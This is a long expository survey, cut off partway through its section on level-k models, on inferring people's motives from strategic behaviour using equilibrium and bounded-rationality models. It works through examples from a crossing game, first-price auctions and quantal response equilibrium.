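# Bounded rationality and equilibrium models in inferring what people want from their social behaviour

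## What it means to infer motives from social behaviour

Inferring motives from social behaviour means estimating what people care about from how they treat one another, such as what they bid, whom they help and when they give way. Economists, psychologists and computer scientists all attempt this, and they all meet the same difficulty. A person's actions depend on what she wants, what she expects others to do and how well she thinks the matter through, and an observer usually can't see the last two. The observer therefore has to assume a behavioural model, which links a person's wants and situation to her actions. The classic models come from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. They assume that players reason without error and predict one another correctly. Real people often do neither, so it matters how much the inferred motives depend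 on the model the observer assumed.

### Two drivers at a crossing

*Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bergerson, 2021) gives a small example that illustrates most of the problem. Two drivers approach a crossing from perpendicular streets, and each can stop or go. The table gives the result for the first driver, then for the second.

| | Second driver stops | Second driver goes |
|---|---|---|
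| First driver stops | 4, 4 | 1, 5 |
| First driver goes | 5, 1 | 0, 0 |

A game consists of a set of players, the actions open to each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. The payoff is what a player receives under the rules, such as money in an experiment. The reward is what the player cares about, and it may differ from the payoff because she may also care what happens to the other players.

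The first driver's best response is the action with the higher expected reward given her belief, which is the probability she assigns to each action the other driver might take. If she believes he will stop with probability p, her expected payoff is 4p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 3p from stopping and 5p from going. If she cares only about her own payoff, she should stop when p is below one half and go when it is above.

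A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which each player best-responds to what the others actually do. The crossing has three equilibria. In two of them, one driver stops and the other goes. In the third, each driver stops half the time at random, so each of the four combinations occurs a quarter of the time and each driver averages 2.5 points. Both drivers stopping would give the largest total, but this is not an equilibrium between selfish drivers because either could gain a point by going. The definition matters to an observer because it implies that players' beliefs about each other are correct. The observer can therefore count how often drivers stop and take that frequency as what every driver expects.

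Suppose the observer sees one driver stop. If the driver thinks other drivers stop 20% of the time, stopping earns her 1.6 and going earns 1.0, so pure selfishness explains her choice. If she thinks they stop 80% of the time, stopping earns 3.4 and going earns 4.0, so a selfish driver would have gone.

To explain the second case while still assuming that she best-responds, the observer has to change the reward. The simplest change is to add the other driver's payoff, multiplied by some weight w. With p at 80%, the other driver gets 4.2 on average if she stops and 0.8 if she goes. She prefers to stop when 3.4 + 4.2w is at least 4.0 + 0.8w, which requires a w of at least 0.6/3.4, or about 0.18, so she must value a point for him at nearly a fifth of a point for herself. In general, w must be at least (2p − 1)/(5 − 2p), which rises to one third for a driver who is certain that others will stop.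 In the first case, with p at 20%, the minimum is about −0.13, so even a mildly spiteful driver would have stopped.

The same act, then, can fit selfishness, kindness or mild malice, depending on a belief that the observer cannot see. Watching the driver stop a hundred times at the same crossing would not help, because every stop fits the same pairs of belief and weight. Castillo, Cross and Freer credit Manski's *Identification of decision rules in experiments on simple games* (2002) and a later paper of his with the general point that decision rules cannot be identified separately from beliefs. A quantity is "identified" if enough data of the given kind would determine it.

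The usual solution is to assume that beliefs are correct. *Inferring decision processes from economic experiments* argues in its abstract that an experimenter who wants to learn what types of people there are would then be assuming that her subjects already know. Its method drops the assumption of correct beliefs and gives only bounds on how common each type is. At the crossing, a stop puts a lower bound of −0.2 on the weight when all possible beliefs are allowed, so a single stop rules out only strong spite.

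Even when people's beliefs are right on average, an observer may measure them badly. *Discrete Choice with Generalized Social Interactions* (2026) considers people who act on private information and respond to what they expect others to do. The researcher sees only what others did, and using the average of that behaviour in place of people's expectations can bias the estimate of how strongly people influence one another.

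### The forward problem and the inverse problem

In most of game theory, the analyst knows the rewards, assumes a behavioural model and predicts the behaviour. The inverse problem starts from the behaviour and looks for rewards that would have produced it. Fu, Tacchetti and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Strategic Structures in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, list several names for this problem, including inverse game theory and the inverse equilibrium problem. Inverse reinforcement learning is the version in which behaviour unfolds over many steps and the observer recovers a reward function, a rule that scores each situation and action. The multi-agent form does this for several people who affect one another.

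Predicting behaviour from rewards and inferring rewards from behaviour can both have more than one answer. The crossing has three equilibria even when its rewards are fully known, and Fu and colleagues point out that infinitely many games are compatible with any one equilibrium. Researchers narrow the search by restricting the form of the reward. In a driving version of the problem, *Inverse Learning in 2×2 Games* (Aguirre Salazar, Moatemri and Tatarenko, 2026) treats each driver's reward as a weighted sum of measurable features, such as urgency, time pressure and the risk of a near-collision, so the task is to find the weights. This restriction means that the observer can only find motives the formula allows for. *Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025) gives an example from social preferences, where concern for others shows up as a dislike of inequality if the formula has no separate term for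 altruism.

Several groups need to infer motives from behaviour. Economists who study auctions see bids, but a bid rarely equals what the item is worth to the bidder, because she also takes her rivals into account. Economists need those values to predict what would happen under other auction rules. Designers of cars and robots want to know what the people around the machine are trying to do. Some builders of AI systems hope to have machines learn human values by observation instead of specifying them by hand.

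In that last use, a wrong inference carries over into the machine's behaviour. In Bergerson's description, the machine first learns a reward function from people and then trains its own behaviour to maximise it. Suppose a self-driving car infers that drivers at a crossing stop out of kindness, when they actually stop because they expect everyone else to go. The error does no harm while those expectations last. Once drivers come to expect that others will stop, the selfish ones no longer give way, but the car still relies on them to do so. Fu and colleagues report a related failure, in which rewards learned naively from one set of players led to undesirable behaviour when optimised against different players.

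### Bounded rationality

Herbert Simon, the American social scientist who won the 1978 Nobel prize in economics, gave the gap between real and ideal reasoners its standard name, bounded rationality. His dictionary entry *Rationality, bounded* (2008) defines it as rational choice that takes into account the decision-maker's limits of both knowledge and computational capacity. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon had already set out to replace the "global rationality" of economic theory with behaviour that fits the information and computing power people possess. He used game theory as an example of a standard people cannot meet, since their reasoning is at best a "crude and simplified approximation" to the kind its models imply.

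In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, Simon (1978) sorted the limits on people's rationality into failures to know all the alternatives, uncertainty about outside events, and inability to calculate consequences. He proposed that people instead search until they find the first option that meets their level of aspiration, which he called satisficing. In his 1955 paper, he used chess to show how much work this saves. Sixteen moves in the middle of a game allow roughly 10²⁴ legal continuations, but by looking only for clearly winning positions, Simon had to examine fewer than a hundred.

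In one form of the rule in that paper, the person looks for an action whose possible outcomes are all satisfactory. A driver who is satisfied with anything short of a crash would stop, because stopping yields an acceptable 4 or 1, while going might yield 0. She stops however likely the other driver is to stop, and even if she doesn't care about him. An observer who assumed that she was making a best response, and that she saw an 80% chance of him stopping, would still credit her with a kindness weight of 0.18.

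Simon started with a puzzle about motives. In the mid-1930s he studied Milwaukee's public playgrounds, which the school board and the public works department ran together. The heads of the two agencies seemed to agree on their objectives and did not seem to be competing for power, but they fought continually over how to divide the money between maintenance and play supervision. According to textbook economics, they should have weighed the return on one activity against the return on the other. Simon concluded that they couldn't, because nobody knew how spending affected results, and because one man thought of a playground as a green space while the other thought of it as a place for children to play under guidance. An observer who assumed perfect reasoning might have concluded that the two men had different goals.

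Simon also argued that when each player in a game tries to outguess the others, it is virtually impossible to define the rational choice unambiguously. The crossing is a mild case of this problem. It has three equilibria, so a driver who departs from one of them may not have made a mistake.

### Where real players depart from the ideal

Later work on games has mostly relaxed the ideal by allowing players to choose imperfectly, act on inaccurate beliefs, or stop reasoning before they have fully worked out the game.

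People's choices are noisy because they slip, get distracted, or barely notice small differences in reward. A common model of this noise is the logit response, in which people are more likely to choose better actions but don't always do so. Under this rule, a selfish driver who expects 80% of others to stop would stop about 35% of the time if the rule's precision were set to 1. If selfish drivers stop that often, seeing a driver stop once is weak evidence that she is courteous.

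Beliefs can be wrong or based on shallow reasoning. Level-k models, for instance, describe players who think only a fixed number of steps ahead. Two drivers who reason to different depths can act differently even if they have the same motives. A driver who expects everyone else to go will stop, while a driver who expects everyone else to reason that way and stop will go.

People also learn by trial, so their behaviour today reflects what happened to them yesterday. Suppose two selfish drivers meet every morning, and each responds to what the other did last time. If both went yesterday, both stop today, and if both stopped, both go. They therefore both stop every other day, though neither does so out of consideration.

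These departures are hard to tell apart by observing behaviour. *Errors in Learning from Others' Choices* (2021) distinguishes failing to best-respond to one's own beliefs from having wrong beliefs about others, and argues that an experimenter cannot tell from choice data alone which occurred. Its experiment therefore collects people's beliefs as well as their choices.

Bergerson's 2021 review, written at the Stanford Existential Risk Initiative, was an early attempt to address this question across multi-agent reward learning as a whole. Bergerson distinguishes noise, or random variation, from biases and heuristics, which push choices in a consistent direction and can therefore skew an inference. He then examines how existing methods handle each, and which alternatives to Nash equilibrium suit real people better. Most of the methods reviewed handle imperfection through maximum entropy, which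 assumes that a whole course of action becomes exponentially more likely as its total reward rises. This assumption is close to the logit response. Bergerson concludes that Nash equilibrium is ill-suited to human behaviour and that looser concepts do better.

The second half of that conclusion went somewhat beyond the evidence. The studies used different tasks, from grid worlds to taxi routes, and different measures of success. The review directly compares Nash equilibrium with a looser concept only once. That concept is correlated equilibrium, in which players may coordinate through a shared signal such as a traffic light, and both concepts recovered the true rewards of two small games almost perfectly. Bergerson suggests this may be because the games had no noise, and asks for closer comparisons in harder settings. The case against Nash rested more on findings about people and computation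 from psychology and complexity theory than on comparisons of how well each concept recovers rewards.

The field has since moved in the direction the review suggested. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) calls inference from Nash equilibrium generally ill-posed in competitive games and describes a growing reliance on models of bounded rationality. *Suboptimality Loss for Inverse Learning from Imperfect Equilibria* (2026) requires only that the observed play be approximately an equilibrium. Rejecting the assumption of exact equilibrium still leaves open which model should replace it and how much that choice changes the inferred motives.

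### What each kind of evidence can show

In his Nobel lecture, Simon proposed a test that suits the inverse problem well. He said that before acting on a conclusion, one should check how much it would change under different assumptions about how people decide. One can trust the conclusion more if it changes little, and should otherwise use it cautiously until someone finds out which assumption is right.

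Part of that test needs no data. A proof can establish whether a reward is identified under a given model, and how large an error follows when the model is misspecified, meaning that it differs from how people really choose, but a proof cannot establish which model describes people.

In a laboratory experiment, the experimenter sets the payoffs, can change them, and can ask the players what they expect of one another, so she can check a model's predictions against choices made under known rules. But she doesn't control the reward, which depends on how each player values the outcome. A player who gives up some of her own payoff to cooperate may be acting out of kindness or by mistake.

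A researcher knows the true reward only in a simulation, where she sets it herself. Aguirre Salazar and colleagues simulated a game with the same structure as the crossing, using weights they had chosen between 0.3 and 0.7, and then tried to recover the weights under different behavioural models. From 1,000 observations, a method that assumed correlated equilibrium had an average error of 0.114, and one that assumed noisy, adapting players had an average error of 0.433. With 2,000 observations, the errors fell to 0.084 and 0.131. The simulated players followed a correlated equilibrium by construction, so the test favoured the method that assumed one. Such a test measures how much error a wrong model adds when the right one is known, but not how often real drivers behave like the simulated ones.

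Field data come from real bidders, power companies and road users with something at stake, the kind of people and firms whose motives the methods are meant to infer. Researchers usually cannot observe the true reward in these settings. They can check whether a model predicts behaviour it was not fitted to, and sometimes they can compare an inferred value with an independent record, such as a firm's costs. A good prediction gives some confidence in a model, but two models can predict the same act and imply different motives for it, as in the example of the driver who stops at the crossing.

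## Theory: reading payoffs off an equilibrium

An observer who assumes a Nash equilibrium can use the observed frequencies of people's actions in place of their unseen beliefs. A player's reward then has to satisfy one inequality for each action she passed over. Write R(a, b) for her reward when she takes action a and the others take b, and q(b) for how often the others take b. If she chose a, then for every alternative a′,

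Σ q(b) R(a, b) ≥ Σ q(b) R(a′, b),

where the sums run over everything the others might do. The observer knows the frequencies, so the inequalities are linear in the unknown rewards, and computers solve large systems of that kind quickly. Barbara, Poiani and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games*, build a method for two-player games on this fact. They count how often each player takes each action, then return every pair of reward tables that would make those frequencies an equilibrium. They call this collection the feasible payoff set, and its size determines how much an observer can learn.

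### Recovering values from bids

The approach works best in auctions, where the rules fix most of the reward. In a first-price sealed-bid auction, each of N bidders submits a secret bid, and the highest bidder wins and pays her bid. The observer sees the bids and wants to know v, each bidder's value for the item. The standard model assumes that bidders draw their values independently from the same distribution, that each knows only her own value, and that each maximises her expected profit.

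Let G(b) be the share of bids below b, and let g(b) be the density of bids at b, which is the rate at which G rises there. A bid of b beats one rival with probability G(b) and all N − 1 rivals with probability G(b)^(N−1). The bidder's expected profit is therefore

(v − b) G(b)^(N−1).

Raising the bid slightly has a cost and a benefit. She pays more whenever she wins, which costs her G(b)^(N−1) per unit of extra bid. She also wins more often, which is worth (v − b)(N − 1) G(b)^(N−2) g(b) per unit. At her best bid the two are equal:

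(v − b)(N − 1) G(b)^(N−2) g(b) = G(b)^(N−1).

Dividing both sides by (N − 1) G(b)^(N−2) g(b) and adding b gives

v = b + G(b) / (g(b)(N − 1)).

The fraction is the amount by which the bidder bids below her value. The equilibrium assumption enters through G. She acts on her beliefs about her rivals' bids, and the observer replaces those beliefs with the bids people actually made.

Suppose three bidders' bids are spread evenly from 0 to 20. Then G(b) is b/20 and g(b) is 1/20, so G(b)/g(b) equals b. Dividing this by N − 1 = 2 and adding the bid gives v = 1.5b, so a bid of 12 implies a value of 18. A bidder with that value who bids 12 beats both rivals 36% of the time and expects a profit of 6 × 0.36 = 2.16. She would expect 2.00 from bidding 10 and 1.96 from bidding 14.

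*Are Structural Estimates of Auction Models Reasonable?* (Bajari and Hortacsu, 2003) traces the method to a 1994 paper by Elyakime, Laffont, Loisel and Vuong, which Guerre, Perrigne and Vuong extended in 2000. The economist estimates G and g by smoothing the observed bids, applies the formula to each bid, and obtains the distribution of values without assuming its shape. Bajari and Hortacsu, who tested the formula on laboratory bids with known values, concede that many researchers find its premise implausible, because a bidder's equilibrium strategy solves a complicated differential equation. The economist needs only the bids and the condition that each bid was the best available, and does not have to solve that equation.

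The answer does depend on what the observer assumes about the bidders. If they differ from one another, each faces her own set of rivals, and the formula for bidder i becomes

v = b + 1 / Σ (g_j(b) / G_j(b)),

where the sum runs over her rivals j. Suppose that one of her two rivals never bids above 10 while the other still bids evenly between 0 and 20. A bid of 12 now has only one rival to beat, and the value it implies rises from 18 to 24.

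The inferred value also depends on how much bidders dislike risk. In a version that Bajari and Hortacsu take from Campo, a bidder's reward from a profit of x is x^θ, where θ is 1 for someone indifferent to risk and smaller for someone who dislikes it. With identical bidders, this multiplies the fraction in the formula by θ. If θ is one half, the evenly spread bids imply v = 1.25b, so the bidder who bid 12 has a value of 15. These bids fit perfectly whether we assume bidders are indifferent to risk or dislike it. Bajari and Hortacsu chose data in which the number of bidders varied because some of their models could not be identified otherwise.

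### Correlated equilibrium

A Nash equilibrium requires players to choose independently. In a correlated equilibrium, a signal such as a traffic light randomly selects a combination of actions. Each player sees only her own part, and no player can gain by doing something else. Every Nash equilibrium is also a correlated equilibrium, but many correlated equilibria are not Nash equilibria.

Suppose a signal at the crossing picks one of three outcomes with equal probability: both drivers stop, only the first stops, or only the second stops. A driver told to go knows that the other will stop, so she earns 5 by going and would earn 4 by stopping. A driver told to stop thinks the other is equally likely to stop or go, and expects 2.5 points either way. Neither driver gains by disobeying the signal. Drivers average 3.33 points, more than the average driver gets in any of the crossing's three Nash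 equilibria. Waugh, Ziebart and Bagnell point out in *Computational Rationalization* (2018) that players can reach correlated play without an actual signal or any communication, because some simple learning rules converge to it when the game is repeated.

The original version of that paper, by Waugh, Ziebart and Bagnell (2011), introduced a method called inverse correlated equilibrium. The method treats the reward as a weighted sum of features with unknown weights, as in the driving study by Aguirre Salazar and colleagues. For a driver choosing a route home, the features might be travel time, distance, fuel and time spent standing still.

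The method relies on regret, which often means how much more a player would have earned by playing the best single action throughout. Waugh and colleagues also consider narrower changes, such as a driver taking the side road whenever she took the motorway. The observer can work out how each change would have altered features such as travel time and fuel use. If the side road would have saved five minutes on average but used an extra half-litre of fuel, the driver's regret is five times the value she places on a minute minus half the value she places on a litre.

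The observer then looks for a prediction, meaning a probability for each combination of routes, that involves no more regret than the observed behaviour. Because the observer doesn't know the weights, this must hold for every possible set of weights. Waugh and colleagues prove that these infinitely many conditions reduce to a finite set of linear ones. For each change a player could make, the predicted list of feature gains must be a weighted average of the lists calculated from observed play. Otherwise, some set of weights would give the predicted list more regret than any of the observed lists. The drivers do not have to be in equilibrium, since the prediction may involve as much regret as their observed play.

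Many predictions usually meet these conditions. Waugh and colleagues choose the one with the highest entropy, −Σ σ(a) log σ(a), where σ(a) is the probability of outcome a. This is the most spread-out prediction that the conditions allow, and it has the smallest worst-case error by a standard measure called log-loss. It takes the form

σ(a) ∝ exp(−Σ λ_f · r_f(a)),

where r_f(a) lists the feature gains from change f at outcome a, and λ_f is a list of weights that the algorithm finds. Outcomes that leave players with a lot to regret get low probabilities. Each λ_f can be interpreted as a set of reward weights, and averaging them gives a single estimate of what the players care about.

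To test the method, Waugh and colleagues simulated seven drivers who each had four routes home, which makes 16,384 possible outcomes. The drivers cared mostly about time and a little about fuel. The method came close to its best accuracy after 16 observations, while a simple tally of outcomes needed about 10,000 observations to overtake it. The method also predicted what the drivers would do after a change, such as a new highway. Its log-loss on these predictions was 3.09, compared with 4.18 for a logistic model, about 6.8 for uniform guessing and about 2.7 for the true behaviour.

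The simulated drivers followed an approximate correlated equilibrium, so the test suited the method. It measured how well the method predicted behaviour and did not compare the inferred weights with the true ones. The 2011 abstract describes a way to both recover a reward function and predict behaviour, while the 2018 abstract mentions only prediction.

### What the computer has to solve

Correlated equilibrium is also easier to compute than Nash equilibrium. When the rewards are known, its conditions are linear in the probabilities of the outcomes, so a linear program can find one. Nash equilibrium also requires players to randomise independently, which makes the problem nonlinear because different players' unknown probabilities are multiplied together. Freihaut and Ramponi (2024), in *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call computing even one Nash equilibrium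 intractable in general-sum Markov games, which unfold over many steps and in which one player's gain need not be another's loss.

An observer who works backwards avoids some of this difficulty, because the players have already found the equilibrium. The difficulty returns if she wants to predict what they will do under new rules, or if her method repeatedly guesses the rewards, solves the game and compares the result with the data. Fu and colleagues avoid the repeated solving by taking one player at a time, holding everyone else's observed behaviour fixed, and solving an ordinary single-person problem. *Efficient Inverse Multiagent Learning* (Goktas, Greenwald and colleagues, 2024) gives algorithms that run in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. These algorithms must be able to query the payoffs and how they respond to small changes.

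Games with many players are also difficult because the table of outcomes grows exponentially with the number of players. Twenty drivers with four routes each can choose over a trillion combinations of routes. In *Inverse Game Theory*, Kuleshov and Schrijvers (2016) study succinct games, whose payoffs can be described with only a few parameters. In a congestion game, for instance, the time a trip takes depends only on how many cars use each road. They show how to find, in polynomial time, payoffs for such games that are consistent with a given correlated equilibrium.

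That result requires the observer to know the structure of the game, such as which players affect one another. According to Freihaut and Ramponi, Kuleshov and Schrijvers found the problem NP-hard when the structure is unknown, so an efficient general method is unlikely. This limits the computational argument for assuming equilibrium in social settings, where an observer may not know whose opinion a person cares about.

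### What perfect players leave hidden

Even if players reason perfectly and the observer has unlimited data, much of the reward stays undetermined. A reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour, because a person indifferent to everything has no reason to prefer one action to another. Doubling all of a driver's rewards, or adding ten points to each, also leaves her choices unchanged. Her choices can show how she trades her own points against another driver's, but not whether she cares more about the outcome than he does.

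Any part of a player's reward that depends only on what others do also drops out, because it is the same whichever action she takes. Suppose a driver is delighted whenever the other driver stops, and the delight is worth ten points to her whether she stops or goes. It adds the same amount to the value of stopping and of going, so it doesn't affect how she drives. This is a serious gap for anyone who studies social motives, because a person may care deeply about how others behave or fare, but an observer will see it only where her own actions affect them.

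An observer who sees only one equilibrium also learns nothing about situations that never arise in it. Freihaut and Ramponi use the example of the stag hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag together or settle separately for hares. If both always hunt the stag, the observer learns only that each likes this at least as much as hunting hares while the other hunts the stag. Their payoffs when the other hunts hares could be anything. Freihaut and Ramponi give two reward tables that fit the behaviour. In one, the stag is the better choice whatever the other hunter does, and in the second, both hunting hares is a disaster. In the real game, by contrast, both hunting hares is also an equilibrium.

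Fu and colleagues ran their own method on a game of chicken, which resembles the crossing but has a much worse crash. They gave the method one equilibrium, in which one driver always swerves and the other always goes straight. It returned rewards in which the first driver prefers swerving and the second prefers going straight, whatever the other does, so the inferred drivers have no conflict. An observer who trusted this result would think the first driver likes giving way, when she does so only to avoid a crash.

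When a game has several equilibria, different groups may settle on different ones. Suppose that in 70% of towns the eastbound driver always stops for the northbound driver, and in the rest the northbound driver always stops. All the drivers are selfish and best-respond to local custom. An observer who pools the towns and assumes a single Nash equilibrium sees eastbound drivers stop 70% of the time and northbound drivers 30%. To explain why each type does both, she has to infer payoffs that make them indifferent between stopping and going. By the formula for the crossing, this requires a weight on the other's payoff of about −0.09 for eastbound drivers and 0.11 for northbound drivers. She would wrongly conclude that eastbound drivers are slightly spiteful and northbound drivers slightly kind.

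One remedy is to restrict the form of the reward. Fu and colleagues tested this in simulated first-price auctions with four bidders. They inferred one bidder's reward, then lowered her rivals' average values by 1 and let her bid according to the inferred reward. When they inferred only her average value for the item, she earned 0.458, close to the 0.464 available to a bidder who knew the true reward. When they fitted a flexible neural network instead, she earned 0.366, no better than the 0.386 from copying her old bidding strategy. The network had done fairly well against the original rivals, so the ambiguity did little harm until the rivals changed. Fu and colleagues also suggest watching the same person play against different people, since play against each new opponent can reveal rewards that earlier play did not.

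Other researchers use a rule to choose one reward from the feasible set. Cui and colleagues (2025), in another paper titled *Inverse Game Theory*, choose a central point called the incenter, which they argue is the most robust choice. Barbara and colleagues prefer to keep the whole set, which has the advantage of keeping the uncertainty visible, and let whoever uses it add assumptions later.

Freihaut and Ramponi tried to shrink the set of possible payoffs by assuming a form of noisy play that gives each game a single equilibrium. This ruled out the strange versions of the stag hunt. In their example, which assumes that both hunters have the same payoffs, the observer can work out how much better it is to hunt stag when the other hunter does, and how much better it is to hunt hares when the other hunter does, but not the four payoffs themselves. They show that, in general, an observer learns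 only the average reward of each action, given how the other player usually behaves.

The reward can be identified up to a constant under two assumptions: one player's gain is the other's loss, and the reward is a sum of two parts, each depending on only one player's action. But the second assumption excludes most of what makes a situation social. At the crossing, for example, going is better than stopping only if the other driver stops, and a sum of this kind cannot represent that.

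The difficulty is greater in games with many steps, because good players avoid whole branches of the game. *Multi-agent imitation learning with function approximation* (Viano, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) studies learners that try to copy an equilibrium without inferring rewards. If a rival deviates and the game reaches a position the experts never visited, the experts' record doesn't show how to respond. It helps to know which positions are similar, or to be able to ask the experts what they would do. But an observer of ordinary social life can rarely ask people to act out situations they avoid.

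### What a single slip does to the inference

Exact equilibrium also implies behaviour that ordinary people constantly deviate from. If a player who best-responds takes two different actions in the same situation, the two must be equally good for her. She never takes a dominated action, meaning one that is worse than some alternative whatever the others do. The model gives such an action zero probability, so a single instance contradicts the model.

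Suppose an observer watches a driver at a crossing where everyone else always goes. Stopping earns her 1 point and gives the other driver 5, while going causes a crash and earns both 0. If she stops 1,000 times out of 1,000, the weight w she puts on the other driver's payoff must be at least −0.2, which is consistent with both selfishness and kindness. Now suppose she is distracted once and goes. Under exact equilibrium, stopping and going must be equally good for her, so 1 + 5w = 0 and w is exactly −0.2. The observer must conclude that she is willing to give up a point to deprive a stranger of five. If the observer's formula allows only weights of zero or more, no weight fits the data and the observer must reject the model.

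Barbara and colleagues prove that more data cannot solve this problem in general. No finite record can distinguish an action a player never takes from one she takes extremely rarely, yet the two cases imply very different sets of rewards. Waugh and colleagues note that the observed behaviour may not be optimal under any reward except trivial ones, such as zero everywhere.

In an auction, the same kind of mistake can go unnoticed because the observer never sees the bidder's true value. The formula always returns a value above the bid, so it cannot show that someone bid too much. If a bidder who values the item at 10 misjudges the auction and bids 12, the formula from the three-bidder example assigns her a value of 18.

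Assuming only an approximate equilibrium partly solves this problem. In an approximate equilibrium, each player's expected reward may fall short of the best available by up to some amount α. The driver who slips once in 1,000 crossings loses very little on average, even if a crash is much worse for her than stopping. With α set to 0.01, her weight could lie anywhere from about −0.2 to 1.8. That range again includes selfishness, but also caring nearly twice as much about strangers as about herself. Barbara and colleagues show that the amount of data needed grows in proportion to 1/α in the worst case, so making α ten times smaller can require ten times as many observations. *Suboptimality Loss for Inverse Learning from Imperfect Equilibria* also covers approximate equilibria, in settings where the circumstances change from one observation to the next.

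A tolerance limits how much payoff a player can lose in total through her mistakes, but does not predict which mistakes she will make. Real people are more likely to choose a slightly worse route than to drive into a crash. An observer who models this pattern can use the frequency of a player's mistakes to infer how much worse the other actions are, whereas a perfect player's choices show only which action is best. *Inverse Game Theory for Stackelberg Games* (2022) finds such an advantage in games where one player moves first and the other responds. Earlier work had shown that similar inference problems are intractable with perfectly rational players, but the paper's method learns efficiently from players whose rationality is bounded.

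## Theory: inferring payoffs from noisy, shallow and learning players

The logit response puts into a formula the idea that people make cheap mistakes more often than costly ones. If u(a) is the reward a player expects from action a, she takes that action with probability

P(a) = exp(λu(a)) / Σ exp(λu(a′)),

where the sum runs over all her actions. The precision λ sets how sharply her choices follow her expected reward. At zero, she chooses at random, and as λ grows without limit, she approaches an exact best response. When λ is 1, she is 2.7 times as likely to take an action worth one point more than another. Doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling λ, so a value of λ means little until we know the units of the reward.

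To run the rule backwards, the observer divides the probability of one action by that of another, which cancels the sum, and takes logarithms:

u(a) − u(b) = ln(P(a)/P(b)) / λ.

The equation gives the size of her preference between two actions, provided the observer knows λ.

The driver in the earlier example stops 999 times out of 1,000 at a crossing where everyone else always goes. Stopping is worth 1 + 5w points more to her than going, where w is the weight she puts on the other driver's payoff. Under exact equilibrium, her single slip implied a w of −0.2, which is clear spite. Under the logit response, 1 + 5w equals ln(999)/λ, or about 6.9/λ. She is selfish if λ is 6.9 and fairly kind, with a w of 0.26, if λ is 3. If she had never slipped, the formula would give no finite value for w, so an observer with few observations also needs some prior idea of which rewards are plausible.

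Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018), in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, trace this kind of model to psychologists who asked people to compare two lights or two sounds and found that the answers became more random as the difference between the two shrank. One derivation adds a random shock to each action's reward and assumes the player chooses the action with the highest total. Independent shocks from an extreme value distribution produce the logit rule, while normally distributed shocks produce a similar rule called probit.

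The shocks can stand for errors, or for things the player cares about that the observer can't see. The driver who went once may have been distracted, or she may have been late for work and meant to go. Both explanations fit the same formula, but she acted against her own wishes only if she was distracted.

### One session of a simple game

The effect of each model is easiest to see on a single data set. *A "Quantal Regret" Method for Structural Econometrics in Repeated Games* (Nisan and Noti, 2018) uses a session from an experiment that Selten and Chmura published in 2008. Four people played as Row and four as Column for 200 rounds, with random rematching after each round. Every player knew all the payoffs. The observer knows three of Row's four payoffs and wants to infer the fourth, x.

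| | Column chooses Left | Column chooses Right |
|---|---|---|
| Row chooses Up | Row earns x (7% of rounds) | Row earns 0 (4%) |
| Row chooses Down | Row earns 9 (61%) | Row earns 10 (28%) |

Column chose Left 68% of the time, so Up was worth 0.68x to Row on average, and Down was worth 0.68 × 9 + 0.32 × 10 = 9.32. In the game's only Nash equilibrium, both players randomise, which Row will do only if Up and Down are worth the same on average. Setting 0.68x equal to 9.32 gives an x of 13.7, but the true value was 10.

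This calculation uses only Column's behaviour, so the observer would infer 13.7 whether Row chose Up in 11% of rounds, as she did, or in 90%. In a mixed Nash equilibrium, a player's own payoffs affect how her opponent randomises but not how she does. Real players do respond to their own payoffs. Goeree and colleagues describe a matching game in which one of Row's winning payoffs is 10 and the other is only 2. Nash equilibrium predicts that Row will still choose each action half the time, but in experiments people favour the action that might win them 10.

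### Quantal response equilibrium

McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, combined noisy choice with correct beliefs. In a quantal response equilibrium (QRE), every player responds noisily to what the others really do, including their noise. In the logit version, each player i chooses action a with probability

σᵢ(a) = exp(λuᵢ(a, σ₋ᵢ)) / Σ exp(λuᵢ(a′, σ₋ᵢ)),

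where σ₋ᵢ lists the other players' probabilities. These equations must hold for all players at once, and McKelvey and Palfrey prove that a solution always exists. As the noise disappears, the solutions approach Nash equilibria.

For a selfish driver at the crossing, stopping is worth 1 − 2p points more than going, where p is the probability that the other driver stops. If λ is 2 or less, the only solution is for both drivers to stop half the time. Above 2, two more solutions appear. When λ is 3, for example, these have one driver stopping 93% of the time and the other 7%. Enough noise (a low enough λ) removes the problem of multiple equilibria, but only by making the drivers insensitive to their payoffs.

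To infer x in the Selten and Chmura session, the observer again uses Column's frequencies as Row's beliefs. Row chose Up 11% of the time and Down 89%, so

0.68x − 9.32 = ln(0.11/0.89)/λ = −2.09/λ,

which gives

x = (9.32 − 2.09/λ) / 0.68.

The estimate of x is 7.6 if λ is 0.5, 10.6 if λ is 1, and 12.7 if λ is 3, and it approaches the Nash answer of 13.7 as λ grows. Row may have avoided Up because it was much worse than Down and she was rather careless, or because it was slightly worse and she was careful. Her choices in this game fit both explanations equally well. A λ of 0.83 would recover the true value of 10, but the observer can't work out that number from Row's choices without already knowing x. The observer would need choices from games in which more of the payoffs are known.

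The shape of the noise matters much less here. If the shocks are normal and have the same spread as the logit shocks at a λ of 1, x comes out at 10.4 instead of 10.6. Any QRE whose shocks are independent and follow the same distribution for both actions puts x below 13.7, because under that assumption people choose the better action more than half the time. Without such an assumption, the observer learns nothing about x, because shocks that systematically favour Up could explain Row's choices at any value. Goeree and colleagues quote a 2008 paper by Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok, which shows that QRE in its most general form can fit any behaviour in any game of this type, but answer that researchers almost always assume independent, identically distributed shocks, and that the model then makes predictions that can fail.

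The same trade-off affects inferences about kindness. In a prisoner's dilemma that Goeree and colleagues discuss, two players earn 8 each if both cooperate and 3.5 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 10 and the cooperator nothing. A selfish player always does better by defecting, yet people cooperated in 20–25% of the later rounds. Selfish players with a λ of 0.4 would cooperate about 22% of the time, but so would players with a λ of 2 who valued a point for the other person at 0.37 of a point for themselves. Without knowing λ, an observer cannot tell whether the players are selfish and careless or more careful and somewhat concerned for others.

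### Players who stop reasoning early

QRE players choose noisily but hold correct beliefs about one another. Level-k models drop the assumption of correct beliefs. A level-0 player chooses at random, a level-1 player best-responds to level-0 players, and a level-2 player best-responds to level-1 players.

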